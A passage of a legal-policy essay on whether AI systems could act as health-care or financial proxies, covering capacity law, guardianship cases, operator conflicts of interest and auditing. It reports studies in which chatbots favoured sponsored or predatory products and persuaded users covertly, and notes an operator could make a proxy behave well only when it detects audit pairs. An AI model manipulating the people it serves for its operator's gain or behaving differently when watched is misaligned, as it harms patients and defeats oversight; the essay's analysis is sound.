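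English law is stricter about which companies qualify. Under *Part 1: Persons who lack capacity* of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, only an adult individual can hold a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. A "trust corporation" can also hold one for property and financial affairs. The Act's official notes define this as the Public Trustee, a corporation that a court appoints as trustee in a particular case, or one that meets the rules for acting as a custodian trustee. A software start-up could not take the role simply by registering as a company. If the widower had appointed his daughter, the document could not have let her appoint her own substitute, though he could have named a replacement himself.

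The same division applies to deputies. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s19* states that a trust corporation may be a deputy for property but not for welfare, and that nobody can become a deputy without consenting, which software cannot meaningfully do. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re TWAH* describes a case in which the Court of Protection approved a trust corporation only after checking that its insurance was adequate and that regulation by the Charity Commission was a sufficient safeguard. The corporation also had to undertake to tell the Public Guardian if it stopped being a trust corporation. A judge could ask an AI operator for similar assurances.

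Both countries already let some companies manage an incapacitated person's money, and both require appointed health-care proxies to be human. Under American guardianship law, however, a company that a court appoints as guardian may also make medical decisions. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports a March 2026 appeal in which judges upheld the appointment of an organisation, Guardian Finance & Advocacy Services, as both guardian and conservator, who manages the person's property. An organisation of this kind that relied heavily on AI would come closer to an AI proxy than any agent lawfully could, and its clients would often be people with nobody else to act for them.

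The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then resign, leaving a company with no people in it and the software in effective control. Other scholars dispute whether the law allows this. If a power of attorney named such a company as agent, the company would meet the requirement that an agent be a "person", but there would be no human to contact.

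### The guardian who signs

More likely, a human would hold the title and software would do the work. The Malloy case involved a similar arrangement, with employees in place of software. Darren Findling, a lawyer and professional guardian, was responsible for two people with serious injuries from car crashes, Mary Ann Malloy and Dana Jenkins. He billed an insurer for looking after their affairs. The invoices listed 56 hours of work by his employees and half an hour by him for Malloy, and 150.8 hours by employees and 1.2 by him for Jenkins. The insurer refused to pay for the employees' work, arguing that he had unlawfully handed over his role.

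Michigan law lets a guardian delegate "powers" to another person for up to 180 days if the guardian uses a power of attorney and notifies the court within a week. Findling had done neither. He replied that his employees had carried out only his duties, such as visits and meetings, and that professional guardians are expected under the law to have staff.

The court held unanimously that a guardian must make the final decision to exercise a power unless he formally delegates it. A power is anything that the statute lists as one, such as consenting to medical treatment, or any other act that changes the rights, duties, liabilities or legal relations of the person under guardianship. Employees may help the guardian reach the decision, and they may carry it out. In the court's example, a guardian may hire someone who knows the local housing options to advise him, and may send an employee to arrange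 the move, but he must choose the home himself.

If the employee went to a meeting about Malloy's care and came back with information, she did nothing wrong. But if she agreed to a new treatment there, the question would be whether she or Findling had made that decision. The invoices did not show which had happened, so the court sent both cases back without deciding whether Findling should be paid.

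Software fits this distinction well. A guardian could use a language model to read medical records, compare care homes, draft a letter to the bank and book the removal van once he had chosen a home. The model could not choose the home or consent to surgery. The guardian also could not formally delegate those decisions to it for 180 days, because the statute allows delegation only to a "person" and requires him to give the court that person's name, address and telephone number. The analogy between software and employees fails on liability. The court warned guardians to expect to answer for their employees' mistakes, as employers generally do. A program is not an employee, so a claim against the guardian would have to be that he was careless in choosing it, relying on it or failing to check it.

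The harder problem is what counts as making the final decision. Guardians' groups told the court that many professional guardians have hundreds of clients. Suppose a guardian has 300 clients and works 1,800 hours a year, or six hours per client. If software sends him one recommendation a week for every client, he has less than seven minutes for each, even if he never visits anyone, speaks to a relative or appears in court. He would probably click "approve" on nearly all of them. The software would then be what the court called the "de facto guardian", even though he formally made the final decisions.

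The court did not say how much thought a decision requires, but it asked whether Findling personally knew about the hearings his staff attended and whether he himself decided what to argue for. This suggests that a guardian who uses software should at least know that he has a particular decision to make, understand the main alternatives, and be able to explain why he chose one. If he cannot say why Malloy moved to one home rather than another, he has not decided where she lives. The test is hard to apply when the guardian is an organisation, because staff make all its decisions and no single person must decide "personally".

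Advocates for older people warned the court that when guardians rely on staff, care becomes impersonal and nobody is sure who is responsible when things go wrong. Guardians replied that doing everything themselves would mean fewer guardians and worse care. Both arguments apply to AI, and the second may be more persuasive there. Software that did the paperwork could give a guardian time to visit the people he is responsible for, provided he did not use it to take on many more.

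Agents and default surrogates face less risk than guardians when they defer to a machine. The uniform Act requires them to use care, diligence and prudence, which a son who approved every prediction without reading it would fail to do. But it also protects him from being sued or prosecuted for a decision made "in a good faith effort" to follow the Act, and according to the comments, the decision need not be reasonable. A court could block his decision if he was not following his mother's wishes, but it would find it much harder to hold him liable. That protection is sensible for an exhausted relative, who might otherwise refuse the job, but it means the law does little to discourage a proxy from deferring to a computer if he sincerely trusts its judgment over his own.

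### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids public bodies to recognise personhood in AI, plants, animals or bodies of water, which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of nature as about AI.

Ohio House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood. They could not marry, own property or serve as company directors or managers, and humans and companies would be responsible for the harm they cause. Claggett told reporters that he was less worried about people marrying robots than about AI taking over a spouse's powers, such as holding a power of attorney or making medical and financial decisions. The bill will lapse when the legislative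 session ends on 31 December 2026 unless it has become law by then.

These measures would change little for Ms P. In Utah, the word "individual" would prevent her from appointing an AI system as her agent even if the state had never passed its personhood law. It also prevents her from appointing a hospital corporation, which is already a legal person. The measures still allow more likely arrangements. A company may hold the widower's power of attorney and run the software under its own name, and a guardian may approve the software's recommendations. Ohio's bill would make it harder to put software formally in charge of such a company, and its liability rules could help a family find someone to sue.

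Bans on AI personhood would matter more if a legislature later decided to allow AI proxies. It could do so without making the software a legal person, by letting patients authorise a system and holding its operator responsible for what it does. A blanket ban on personhood would not obviously prevent this, though opponents would certainly cite it.

### Could software be a fiduciary?

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li makes a similar proposal in company law. She proposes that companies put AI systems on their boards as independent directors, the outsiders who are supposed to oversee management. Human outsiders often fall short because they have ties to the managers and too little time or information. An AI system could read everything and would have no such ties.

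Much of this also applies to patients. The uniform Act requires agents to put the patient's wishes before their own. Software has no inheritance to protect, unlike the widower's daughter, and it could also review every bill and medical note, which few relatives can manage.

But a director has only one vote on a board. If an artificial director misjudges a merger, its human colleagues can outvote it, and the shareholders may own shares in other companies. An AI proxy would decide alone, for a patient who cannot spread the risk of a bad decision. The comparison therefore better supports giving an AI something like a seat on the ethics committee for an unrepresented patient than giving it sole authority.

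In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum imagined an AI system gradually taking over the management of a trust. It starts by advising a human trustee, who later does little except sign what it recommends. Finally, someone setting up a new trust asks why she should pay for a human. Solum took seriously the objections that a program cannot compensate anyone or be punished, and that it may lack the judgement to deal with unforeseen situations. He thought that insurance could pay for its mistakes, and that a trust could give it routine matters and leave the exceptions to a human.

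His answer on judgement has held up well, since current models cope with unfamiliar situations far better than anything he could have observed. It works less well for medicine than for trusts, because a decision about dialysis is seldom routine to the family. His answer on compensation works for financial losses, since insurance can repay what a system wrongly took from the widower's account, but insurance cannot give Ms P the years she would have had.

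Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant are more sceptical, arguing in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that making AI systems legal persons would let the humans and companies behind them avoid liability. An artificial person with no money is not worth suing, and no court penalty would deter it. Their warning is convincing when the only party to sue is the AI system itself, or a shell company with no staff and a thousand dollars in the bank. It is much weaker if the law makes the operator the fiduciary and requires it to carry insurance.

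Software can comply with fiduciary duties that concern conduct, such as not taking the patient's money. If loyalty also means caring about someone, software may be incapable of it, but so are the trust corporations that English law already allows to manage people's savings. The law judges those corporations by their conduct. It has been less willing to judge by conduct alone when a proxy decides whether a patient lives. One reason for caution is that, as the uniform Act's drafters explained, a proxy is meant to be a check on health-care professionals, and a system that the hospital had chosen and configured would be a poor check on the hospital.

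### What a statute would have to supply

A legislature that wanted to allow AI proxies would first have to decide who is liable for their mistakes. The obvious candidate is the operator, since it chooses the system and deals with the patient. It would have a right to recover from the developer if the model was at fault. The operator would need to be a real business with insurance, as the English court required in *Re TWAH*. The good-faith protection for relatives should not extend to the operator, because a company can sincerely believe in a system that is wrong about one patient in ten, and nobody would pay for those mistakes if good faith were a defence.

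Proving a loss would be another obstacle. The uniform Act's drafters observe that actual damages in this area are often minimal, so they suggest fixed minimum awards, such as $25,000 for falsifying or hiding a directive and $50,000 when a clinician or hospital intentionally breaks its obligations. Sums like these might make an individual doctor careful. But if only one in 50 wrongful decisions by an AI proxy led to a successful claim, a $50,000 award would cost its operator an average of $1,000 per mistake, which might be less than the cost of preventing it. The statute would also have to cover unintentional mistakes, which are the kind a flawed model makes.

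Removing an AI proxy needs more thought than removing a human one. Under the uniform Act, the patient, her proxy, her doctors, her relatives and others close to her can ask a court to stop an agent who is dangerous or unable to follow the rules. The order affects one agent and one patient. If a judge found that an AI proxy had ignored Ms P's plain objections because of a fault in the model, the same fault would probably be affecting everyone else who used it. Someone, probably a regulator, would need the power to suspend the system everywhere, and each of those patients would need another proxy the same day. The simplest solution is to require everyone who appoints an AI proxy to name a human alternate, but the people with the best reason to want an AI proxy have no one to name, so the state would have to provide them with a public guardian.

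The statute would also have to define what the patient had appointed. It could tie her choice to one version of a system and, while she had capacity, require the operator to ask her again before changing it. Once she lost capacity, the operator would have to keep that version running, perhaps for 20 years, or show that the new one decided her recorded cases the same way. If the operator went bankrupt, her appointment would need to pass to the alternate rather than to the buyer of the operator's servers.

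Finally, the patient would need a way to stop the proxy. The rule for default surrogates, whom a patient can dismiss with a gesture even without capacity, seems the right one to copy. The stricter rule for agents protects a choice the patient made while she was well, and a brother dismissed in a moment of delirium may be hurt as well as wrongly excluded. Dismissing a program hurts no one's feelings, though the patient might lose the proxy that would have followed her wishes most accurately, a real loss if she had planned her care around it. The law would then send her to a human, who could still read the system's predictions. A nurse at the bedside would have to be responsible for noticing the gesture and switching the system off.

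## Conflicts of interest when the developer or operator benefits

A nurse's ability to switch off an AI proxy does little to protect Ms P if the operator configured the proxy to benefit itself financially long before Ms P arrived. Nearly every organisation likely to run such a system would gain from some decisions about her and lose from others.

The decision that benefits an operator depends on how it makes money. A hospital that charges for each treatment earns more the longer dialysis continues. But American hospitals usually receive one fixed payment per admission for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so a long stay may cost the hospital money. An insurer saves money when treatment stops. A care home loses a resident's fees when he moves out or dies, so it has a financial reason to keep him alive and in the home, unless his care costs more than his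 fees cover. A bank that managed the widower's savings could earn more by moving them into its own investment funds. The developer may have no stake in any single decision, but it wants fees, data and customers who don't switch to a rival.

### Rules for people with the same conflict

The law already prevents some people with similar interests from acting as proxies. Utah Code's *Disqualification to act as default surrogate* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars the owners, operators, employees and contractors of a nursing home or assisted living facility from being default surrogates for its residents, unless they are members of the resident's family, the person the resident lives with, or that person's descendants.

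Oregon has a similar rule for agents, whom it calls health care representatives. In the Oregon Revised Statutes, *Persons not eligible to serve as health care representative* excludes the patient's attending physician, that physician's employees, and anyone who owns, operates or works for the facility where she is staying. Relatives are exempt, as are facility staff she appointed before she was admitted, and a court can allow others to serve.

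Both states exclude a devoted care-home manager along with a greedy one, presumably because motives are hard to prove afterwards. Oregon's exception for earlier appointments also makes sense, because a woman who chose her friend before moving into the friend's care home did not choose under the home's influence. By the same reasoning, an AI proxy that Ms P appointed at 60 would be less suspect than one a hospital offered her on a form at admission.

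These rules would only partly cover AI operators. Utah's word "contractor" would include a firm that supplied software to a care home. But neither rule mentions insurers, perhaps because nobody expected an insurer to act as a patient's proxy.

In financial matters, the law mostly restricts what a proxy may do. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the American model statute on finances, requires agents to act loyally and to avoid conflicts that would impair their impartiality. Unless the power of attorney says otherwise, an agent who is not the person's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use it to give himself an interest in the person's property. All agents, including close relatives, need express authority to make gifts. In England, the Mental Capacity Act lets an attorney make only reasonable gifts, either on customary occasions such as birthdays or to charities, unless the Court of Protection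 approves more.

The widower's daughter therefore cannot simply give herself his house, but she can choose a cheaper care home for him and inherit the savings. Under the American model Act, an agent who acts carefully in the person's best interest is not liable merely because she also benefits.

One reason to let heirs serve as proxies is that a ban would exclude most of the people who know the patient. Of the 26 proxies whom Howard and colleagues interviewed, 16 were the patient's spouse, partner or child, the people most likely to inherit. People who appoint a daughter also usually know that she will inherit, and trust her anyway. Trust is a weaker justification for default surrogates, whom the patient did not choose, but they often love the patient, and other relatives may be watching them.

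An insurer's AI proxy might have detailed information about Ms P from her records, but it would not love her, and she might never have learned that its operator stood to gain. The exception for relatives is therefore a poor argument for letting companies that stand to gain serve as proxies.

### How an interest enters without a lie

If the law allowed AI proxies and Ms P had appointed one, its operator could influence the decision about her dialysis without falsifying anything in her case.

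The influence could start with the training data. If the system learned from the records of a hospital that charged for each treatment, it would learn that patients like her nearly always have dialysis. The developer also has to choose what training rewards. It could reward the model for matching what patients said they wanted. Rewarding it for avoiding complaints is easier because complaints are already on file, but those records can't show whether patients who died would have objected.

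The operator's instructions, which the model receives with every case, can also create a conflict. An instruction to "consider the burden on the family" sounds humane, but an insurer might also find it profitable. The choice of questions matters too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in simulated shopping agents. A medical system could ask Ms P, while she was well, whether she feared being a burden but never whether she hoped to see a grandchild born, and all her recorded answers would still be genuine.

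An AI system can settle a decision in its operator's favor by limiting the options it compares. A care home's system might compare two of the home's own rooms for a widower and never mention that he could move elsewhere. A bank's system might compare three of the bank's funds and leave out an ordinary savings account.

An operator also has to choose a default for when the system has too little evidence to make a prediction. This default might never apply to Ms P, who has decades of messages, but it could determine almost every decision for an unrepresented patient with a sparse medical record. For such patients, an insurer that set the default to stopping treatment would hardly need to influence the predictions.

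### Ms P at two thresholds

The threshold for recommending that treatment stop is the easiest setting to change. The earlier formula sets it at *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is how many times worse it is to wrongly withhold treatment than to wrongly give it. Suppose Ms P has been on dialysis for three weeks without waking, and the system estimates an 80% probability that she would refuse to continue. An insurer has set *k* at 3, so the threshold is 75% and the system recommends stopping. If a hospital that charges for each treatment had set *k* at 9, the threshold would be 90%, and the same system would recommend continuing, with the same records and the same estimate.

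Suppose 200 patients a year have estimates between the two thresholds, averaging 82%, and further treatment costs $50,000 per patient. If the estimates are accurate, 164 of these patients would refuse further treatment and 36 would want it.

| | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation for Ms P | Stop | Continue |
| Patients denied treatment they wanted | 36 | 0 |
| Patients given treatment they would refuse | 0 | 164 |
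| Who is better off | Insurer saves $10 million | Hospital bills $10 million |

Reasonable people could defend either threshold. The insurer could say it was protecting patients from months on machines they never wanted, and the hospital could say it was erring on the side of life. Both might be sincere, in which case a rule against deception would not apply to either of them. The higher threshold is also not neutral merely because it looks more cautious.

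### An insurer's algorithm in court

The closest real example concerns payment for care, not consent to it. The tool, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. Potter (2026), a longstanding critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need.

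Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and another patient's sued in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. UnitedHealth disputes this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services business, said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

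Even if staff made every decision, they may not have been free to ignore the tool. Internal documents that Potter cites show that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day projection, 1% is about five hours. The target may have applied to averages instead of individual patients, but either way it gave employees a personal reason to agree with the software. An operator could put the same pressure on the people who are supposed to check an AI proxy.

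The complaint also alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so some online posts are wrong to call this a 90% error rate. The low appeal rate matters more because it can leave many wrong denials uncorrected. At those rates, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. If just one in ten of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, 998 wrong denials would stand.

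Appeals are more common across the industry, though still unusual. Potter reports that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. About 12% of those denials led to an appeal, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A patient without capacity needs a proxy to appeal for her. If that proxy were an AI system run by the insurer, it would have to challenge its own operator.

The lawsuit has moved slowly and was still in discovery in March 2026. That month, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) noted a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Other policies may also have changed, so the timing does not prove that the tool caused the increase. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand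 over documents about the tool's design goals, its expected savings and the incentives of the staff who recommended when care should end. It did not order the company to reveal the source code, data or rules behind the predictions.

The plaintiffs say that customers overpaid for insurance that promised review by doctors. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not question prices filed with a regulator. As of August, no one had yet asked the court to certify the case as a class action (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court had yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement.

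A victory for the plaintiffs would give patients like Ms P only limited protection, because the surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that told its customers an algorithm would decide might not break any such promise.

The case makes it easier to understand why five of the 26 proxies Howard and colleagues interviewed feared that a predictor would be used to deny expensive care. Fourteen of the 26 were African American, and Howard and colleagues cite research in which Black Americans were more likely than others to suspect health systems of limiting their treatment. A predictor with an insurer's name on it would probably confirm that suspicion, even if its predictions were good.

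### Chatbots with something to sell

Experiments with chatbots show that an operator can bias a model's recommendations with only a suggestion. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to help users book flights. The background instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines. Each user could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

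Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. That could matter to the widower, whose house makes him look richer than he is. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time. These models are no longer the newest, and a developer could train a model to resist such instructions, but an operator could still choose one that doesn't resist them.

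Users with capacity can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on 12 models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful. Ms P can't type that request, but her children could if they knew to do so and the operator let them.

People also follow sponsored recommendations from chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Among those who used a chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade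 people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those participants reported noticing any bias.

The evidence of harm was weaker than the evidence of influence. Participants persuaded by the chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that choosing a sponsored product does not prove that someone is worse off. But readers can judge a book for themselves, whereas nobody can find out whether Ms P would have been glad to stop dialysis.

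A model may also favour its maker without being instructed to, though the evidence for this is weaker and mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. The effects are smaller in tasks closer to real advice. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models ranked their own company's products only 0.2 places higher than test results justified. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how favourably models treated news stories about their makers, from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (total partiality), and xAI's models scored 0.15. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more optimistic about a forecast when a post tagged Anthropic, two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less optimistic when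 the post tagged Google.

So the operator's instructions look like a bigger risk than any loyalty built into the model. That is fairly good news for regulators, because instructions are written down and an operator can change them quickly. It also means a hospital cannot make an AI proxy impartial just by buying an impartial model.

### Keeping the operator's interest out

The most direct remedy is to extend rules like Utah's and Oregon's to operators, so that a hospital could not run an AI proxy for its own patients, nor an insurer for its own customers. The ban would also have to cover contractors, because an outside firm that sold the system to a hospital would want to keep the contract and would soon learn which settings the hospital preferred. That might leave few operators, because most organisations with the money and records to run an AI proxy sell care, pay for it, or supply someone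 who does.

Governments pay for much of the care of people who lack capacity. A state that ran AI proxies for unrepresented patients and also paid their nursing-home bills would have the same conflict of interest as an insurer, even without shareholders. A charity that runs a hospital also has to cover its costs. Howard and colleagues suggest an independent board to oversee the development and use of a predictor. Such a board could set thresholds and defaults. Keeping its budget separate from the one that pays for care would remove the most direct incentive to save money, but whoever appoints its members could still replace them with people more willing to cut spending.

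A duty of loyalty would apply to any operator. In *AI and Accountability*, researchers at NYU's Information Law Institute point out that agency law has long required human agents to be loyal and careful. They are studying how to verify that AI systems comply and which institutions could enforce it. A breach would be hard to prove. Ms P's children would have to show that the insurer chose 75% to save money, even though 75% is a defensible figure. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case have spent three years on a narrower claim and still have no access to the code.

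Under trust law, if a trustee buys trust property for himself without permission, the beneficiary can usually undo the sale without proving that the price was unfair. A statute could similarly presume disloyalty whenever an operator with a financial stake set the threshold, and leave the operator to prove otherwise. This would work well for the widower's savings, but in Ms P's case it could only deter disloyalty, because a court cannot reverse a death.

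Changing how the operator earns money would reduce the need for proof, but even an ordinary subscription gives it a financial interest in how long the patient lives. An operator that charges $20 a month earns more the longer she lives, while one that takes a single payment in advance saves on running costs if she dies early. These sums are tiny compared with $50,000 of treatment, so either arrangement would create a much smaller conflict of interest than an insurer has.

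However, somebody has to pay the fee, and unrepresented patients are often poor. Advertising could cover the fee but would bring back the conflict of interest. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a cap on chatbot advertising and finds that fewer adverts spoil the service less but also bring in less money to improve it. Users were still better off across the range of caps it examined. The case for banning adverts is stronger for an AI proxy, because the person harmed by bad advice cannot leave for a better service. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors, and adults without capacity have at least as good a claim to that protection.

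Disclosure requires little of companies, and it is the remedy they seem readiest to accept. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft say sponsored content should stay distinct from a chatbot's ordinary answers and should not influence them. But labels alone have little effect. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, some models often failed to mention the sponsorship.

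A label is even less useful to someone in a coma, but disclosure to other people could help. If operators had to publish their thresholds and defaults, a journalist could ask why one insurer's system stopped treatment at 75% when most others required 90%. Ms P could also have read the threshold before she appointed the system or, better still, set it herself while she was well. The operator would then have much less room to serve its own interests, though the developer would still choose the training data and the questions.

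Running the system on the patient's own device would give her more protection. With an open model on her own computer, Ms P could write the instructions and set the threshold, and no insurer could alter them later. She would still depend on whoever trained the model, and on the hospital for an honest account of her prognosis and the available treatments. Somebody would also have to maintain the computer after she lost capacity, probably one of her children, who might inherit from her and could use the password to change her instructions.

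### Compared with a conflicted relative

The widower's daughter has a conflict of interest that no statute removes, and it may be larger than an operator's. If cheaper care saved £60,000 and she was his only heir, she would inherit all of it, while a company on a fixed fee would gain nothing. She might not notice her own motive, and could sincerely come to believe that her father was happier in a smaller room.

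Her conflict, however, affects one person, and the family knows about it. Other families have different conflicts, and some daughters spend too much on care out of guilt. An operator's threshold biases decisions about every patient in the same direction. In the example of 200 patients, 36 people lost treatment they wanted, which could happen even if none of the insurer's employees were callous. Ahmad's proposal that families and doctors be able to appeal to an ethics committee would help some of them, but a hospital's committee may not judge fairly a setting from which the hospital profits.

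An operator's conflict of interest, once found, is easier to correct than a relative's. A regulator could quickly raise a threshold for 200 patients, but nobody can adjust how much a daughter thinks about her inheritance. For the widower's house, a system that charged a fixed fee and had no link to the care home, the bank or the heirs would probably be less conflicted than his daughter, and she could reasonably be required to consider its advice before selling. For Ms P's dialysis, a system run by her insurer or hospital would usually be more conflicted than her children, even if they stood to inherit.

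## How abuse of an AI proxy would be detected

The authorities usually learn of abuse by a human proxy when somebody complains. A daughter might notice that her father's savings have gone, or a bank might query a run of large withdrawals. In England and Wales, they can report an attorney or deputy to the Office of the Public Guardian, which registers powers of attorney and supervises deputies. The Office received 13,183 concerns in 2025–26, 17% more than the year before. It accepted 3,645 for investigation and directed the rest to other services.

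In one case, a local authority reported that attorneys were neglecting someone's care and giving away the person's money. When the attorneys failed to produce accounts, investigators got the records from financial institutions and found that the person was in debt. The person had also suffered serious injuries. The Court of Protection cancelled both powers of attorney and appointed a deputy. In another case, a care home served an eviction notice over unpaid fees. The resident's attorneys had stolen nothing, but they had been too overwhelmed to decide whether to sell the resident's house.

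Thirteen percent of the investigations that closed that year led to court action. Another 82% needed no further action because the investigation had resolved the problem or there was no evidence of one. The investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70. The office's oversight also ends when the person dies, which could happen within days if an attorney wrongly refuses life-saving treatment.

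Deputies must send the office an annual report, and the office commissioned 10,647 visits that year to people with deputies and to others involved in these arrangements. Attorneys file no routine report. The office investigated about one concern for every 2,900 powers of attorney on the register, but nobody knows how much of that low rate is due to honest attorneys and how much to unreported abuse.

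### How American courts watch guardians

American guardians generally report to a court once a year on the person's condition and, if they manage money, on the accounts. Hurme and Robinson (2022) found that some courts monitor guardians closely while others react only to egregious cases. The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* found similar variation in 2020, although most of its about 500 responses came from a few states.

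*Guardianship of Adults* (2025), a report by the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, found that the state's courts lack reliable statewide data on who has a guardian. In the 62 cases the auditors examined, guardians had filed only 74 of 260 annual reports on time. Courts had removed one guardian for poor performance. Another, whose report was 17 months late, had missed two hearings and was the subject of an arrest warrant, but was still the only guardian in the case. One judicial officer told the auditors that monitoring depends on complaints, which leaves people who have no family or cannot speak "very vulnerable".

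In Texas, state reviewers examined 7,590 guardianship files in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly in counties that had done badly before. The Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists 1,569 guardianships that broke the reporting rules, about a third of the active cases. The reviewers also found that 474 of the people under guardianship had died. A court that does not know whether someone is alive is unlikely to notice a questionable decision about her dialysis. Compliance scores improved by an average of 11% in the counties the reviewers revisited, so checking seems to help.

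### Harder to see, easier to test

Ms P could not complain about a bad AI proxy, just as she could not complain about a bad human one. If her son stole from her, her bank records would show missing money, but a biased system may leave only a decision that a careful proxy could also have made. Nobody can check a single prediction against what Ms P would have wanted, so detecting bias requires looking for patterns across many patients. If a system decided for 10,000 people and a bias cut its recommendations to treat from 60% to 55%, 500 fewer people would receive treatment, but each family would see only its own relative's case.

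American law is poorly prepared for someone who finds a pattern of bias in patients' records but does not know the patients. The uniform Act lets people who know a patient ask a court to intervene, and the Uniform Law Commission extends this to public bodies that provide the patient with protective services. A statistician who found a bias in 10,000 records but had never met any of the patients would probably not qualify.

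An auditor can rerun an AI proxy on the same case as often as necessary, changing one fact and having it decide afresh with no memory of its earlier decision. This is a major advantage over human proxies. If Ms P's daughter refuses dialysis for her mother, nobody can erase her memory of that decision and ask her again.

Suppose the auditor suspects that a system recommends treatment for 60% of one insurer's patients and 55% of another's. The obvious method is to compare the two groups. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of patients needed in each group is then:

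*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

The auditor therefore needs about 3,060 patients in total. Even then, a difference might have an innocent explanation, such as one insurer having older customers.

Alternatively, an auditor can run real cases through the proxy twice, changing only the name of the payer. If the bias flips 5% of decisions, all from treating to stopping, 160 cases should produce about eight flips, and the auditor has a slightly better than 80% chance of seeing at least six. If the payer made no difference, any flips would be random and equally likely to go either way, so six flips would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Differences in age and illness cannot explain the result, because both runs use the same patient's case.

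Real language models can answer the same question differently on different days. If 10% of cases flipped towards stopping and 5% flipped the other way, the auditor would need about 470 cases, still far fewer than 3,060. The auditor could reduce the noise by running each version several times.

### What a rerun misses

Changing the payer named on a file reveals only bias that depends on the payer. An insurer that runs a system solely for its own customers doesn't need that kind of bias, because it can lower the threshold for stopping treatment from 90% to 75% for everyone. Changing the insurer's name would then not change the answer in any of the auditor's 160 cases, and the insurer could publish that result as proof of fairness.

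The system might also infer who is paying from a postcode or a clinic's name, so the auditor would need to change those details too. An operator could program the system to behave well when two nearly identical cases arrive within minutes of each other. The auditor should therefore submit the pairs days apart, mixed in with ordinary cases.

Sealed answers would reveal some abuse that reruns miss. While Ms P was well, she could answer 20 questions about treatment and leave five of the answers with an independent body that never shows them to the operator. Once she had lost capacity, an auditor could ask the system to predict those five. Suppose 300 patients did this, leaving 1,500 sealed answers, and 40% of the answers were refusals. If the system's estimates were sound, its average estimated probability of refusal would also be about 40%. An average of 45% would suggest that it overestimated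 how many people wanted treatment to stop. This test would not detect a low threshold either, because the insurer could act too readily on sound estimates. It also requires people to have answered the questions, which few unrepresented patients will have done.

An auditor could detect a low threshold for stopping treatment by sending the same 500 cases to every operator. If most systems continued treatment for a patient who was 80% likely to refuse it and one insurer's system stopped, the insurer would have to explain why. The comparison would help a regulator decide which systems to investigate, but the outlier would not necessarily be wrong, since hospitals that charge for each treatment might all have set their thresholds too high.

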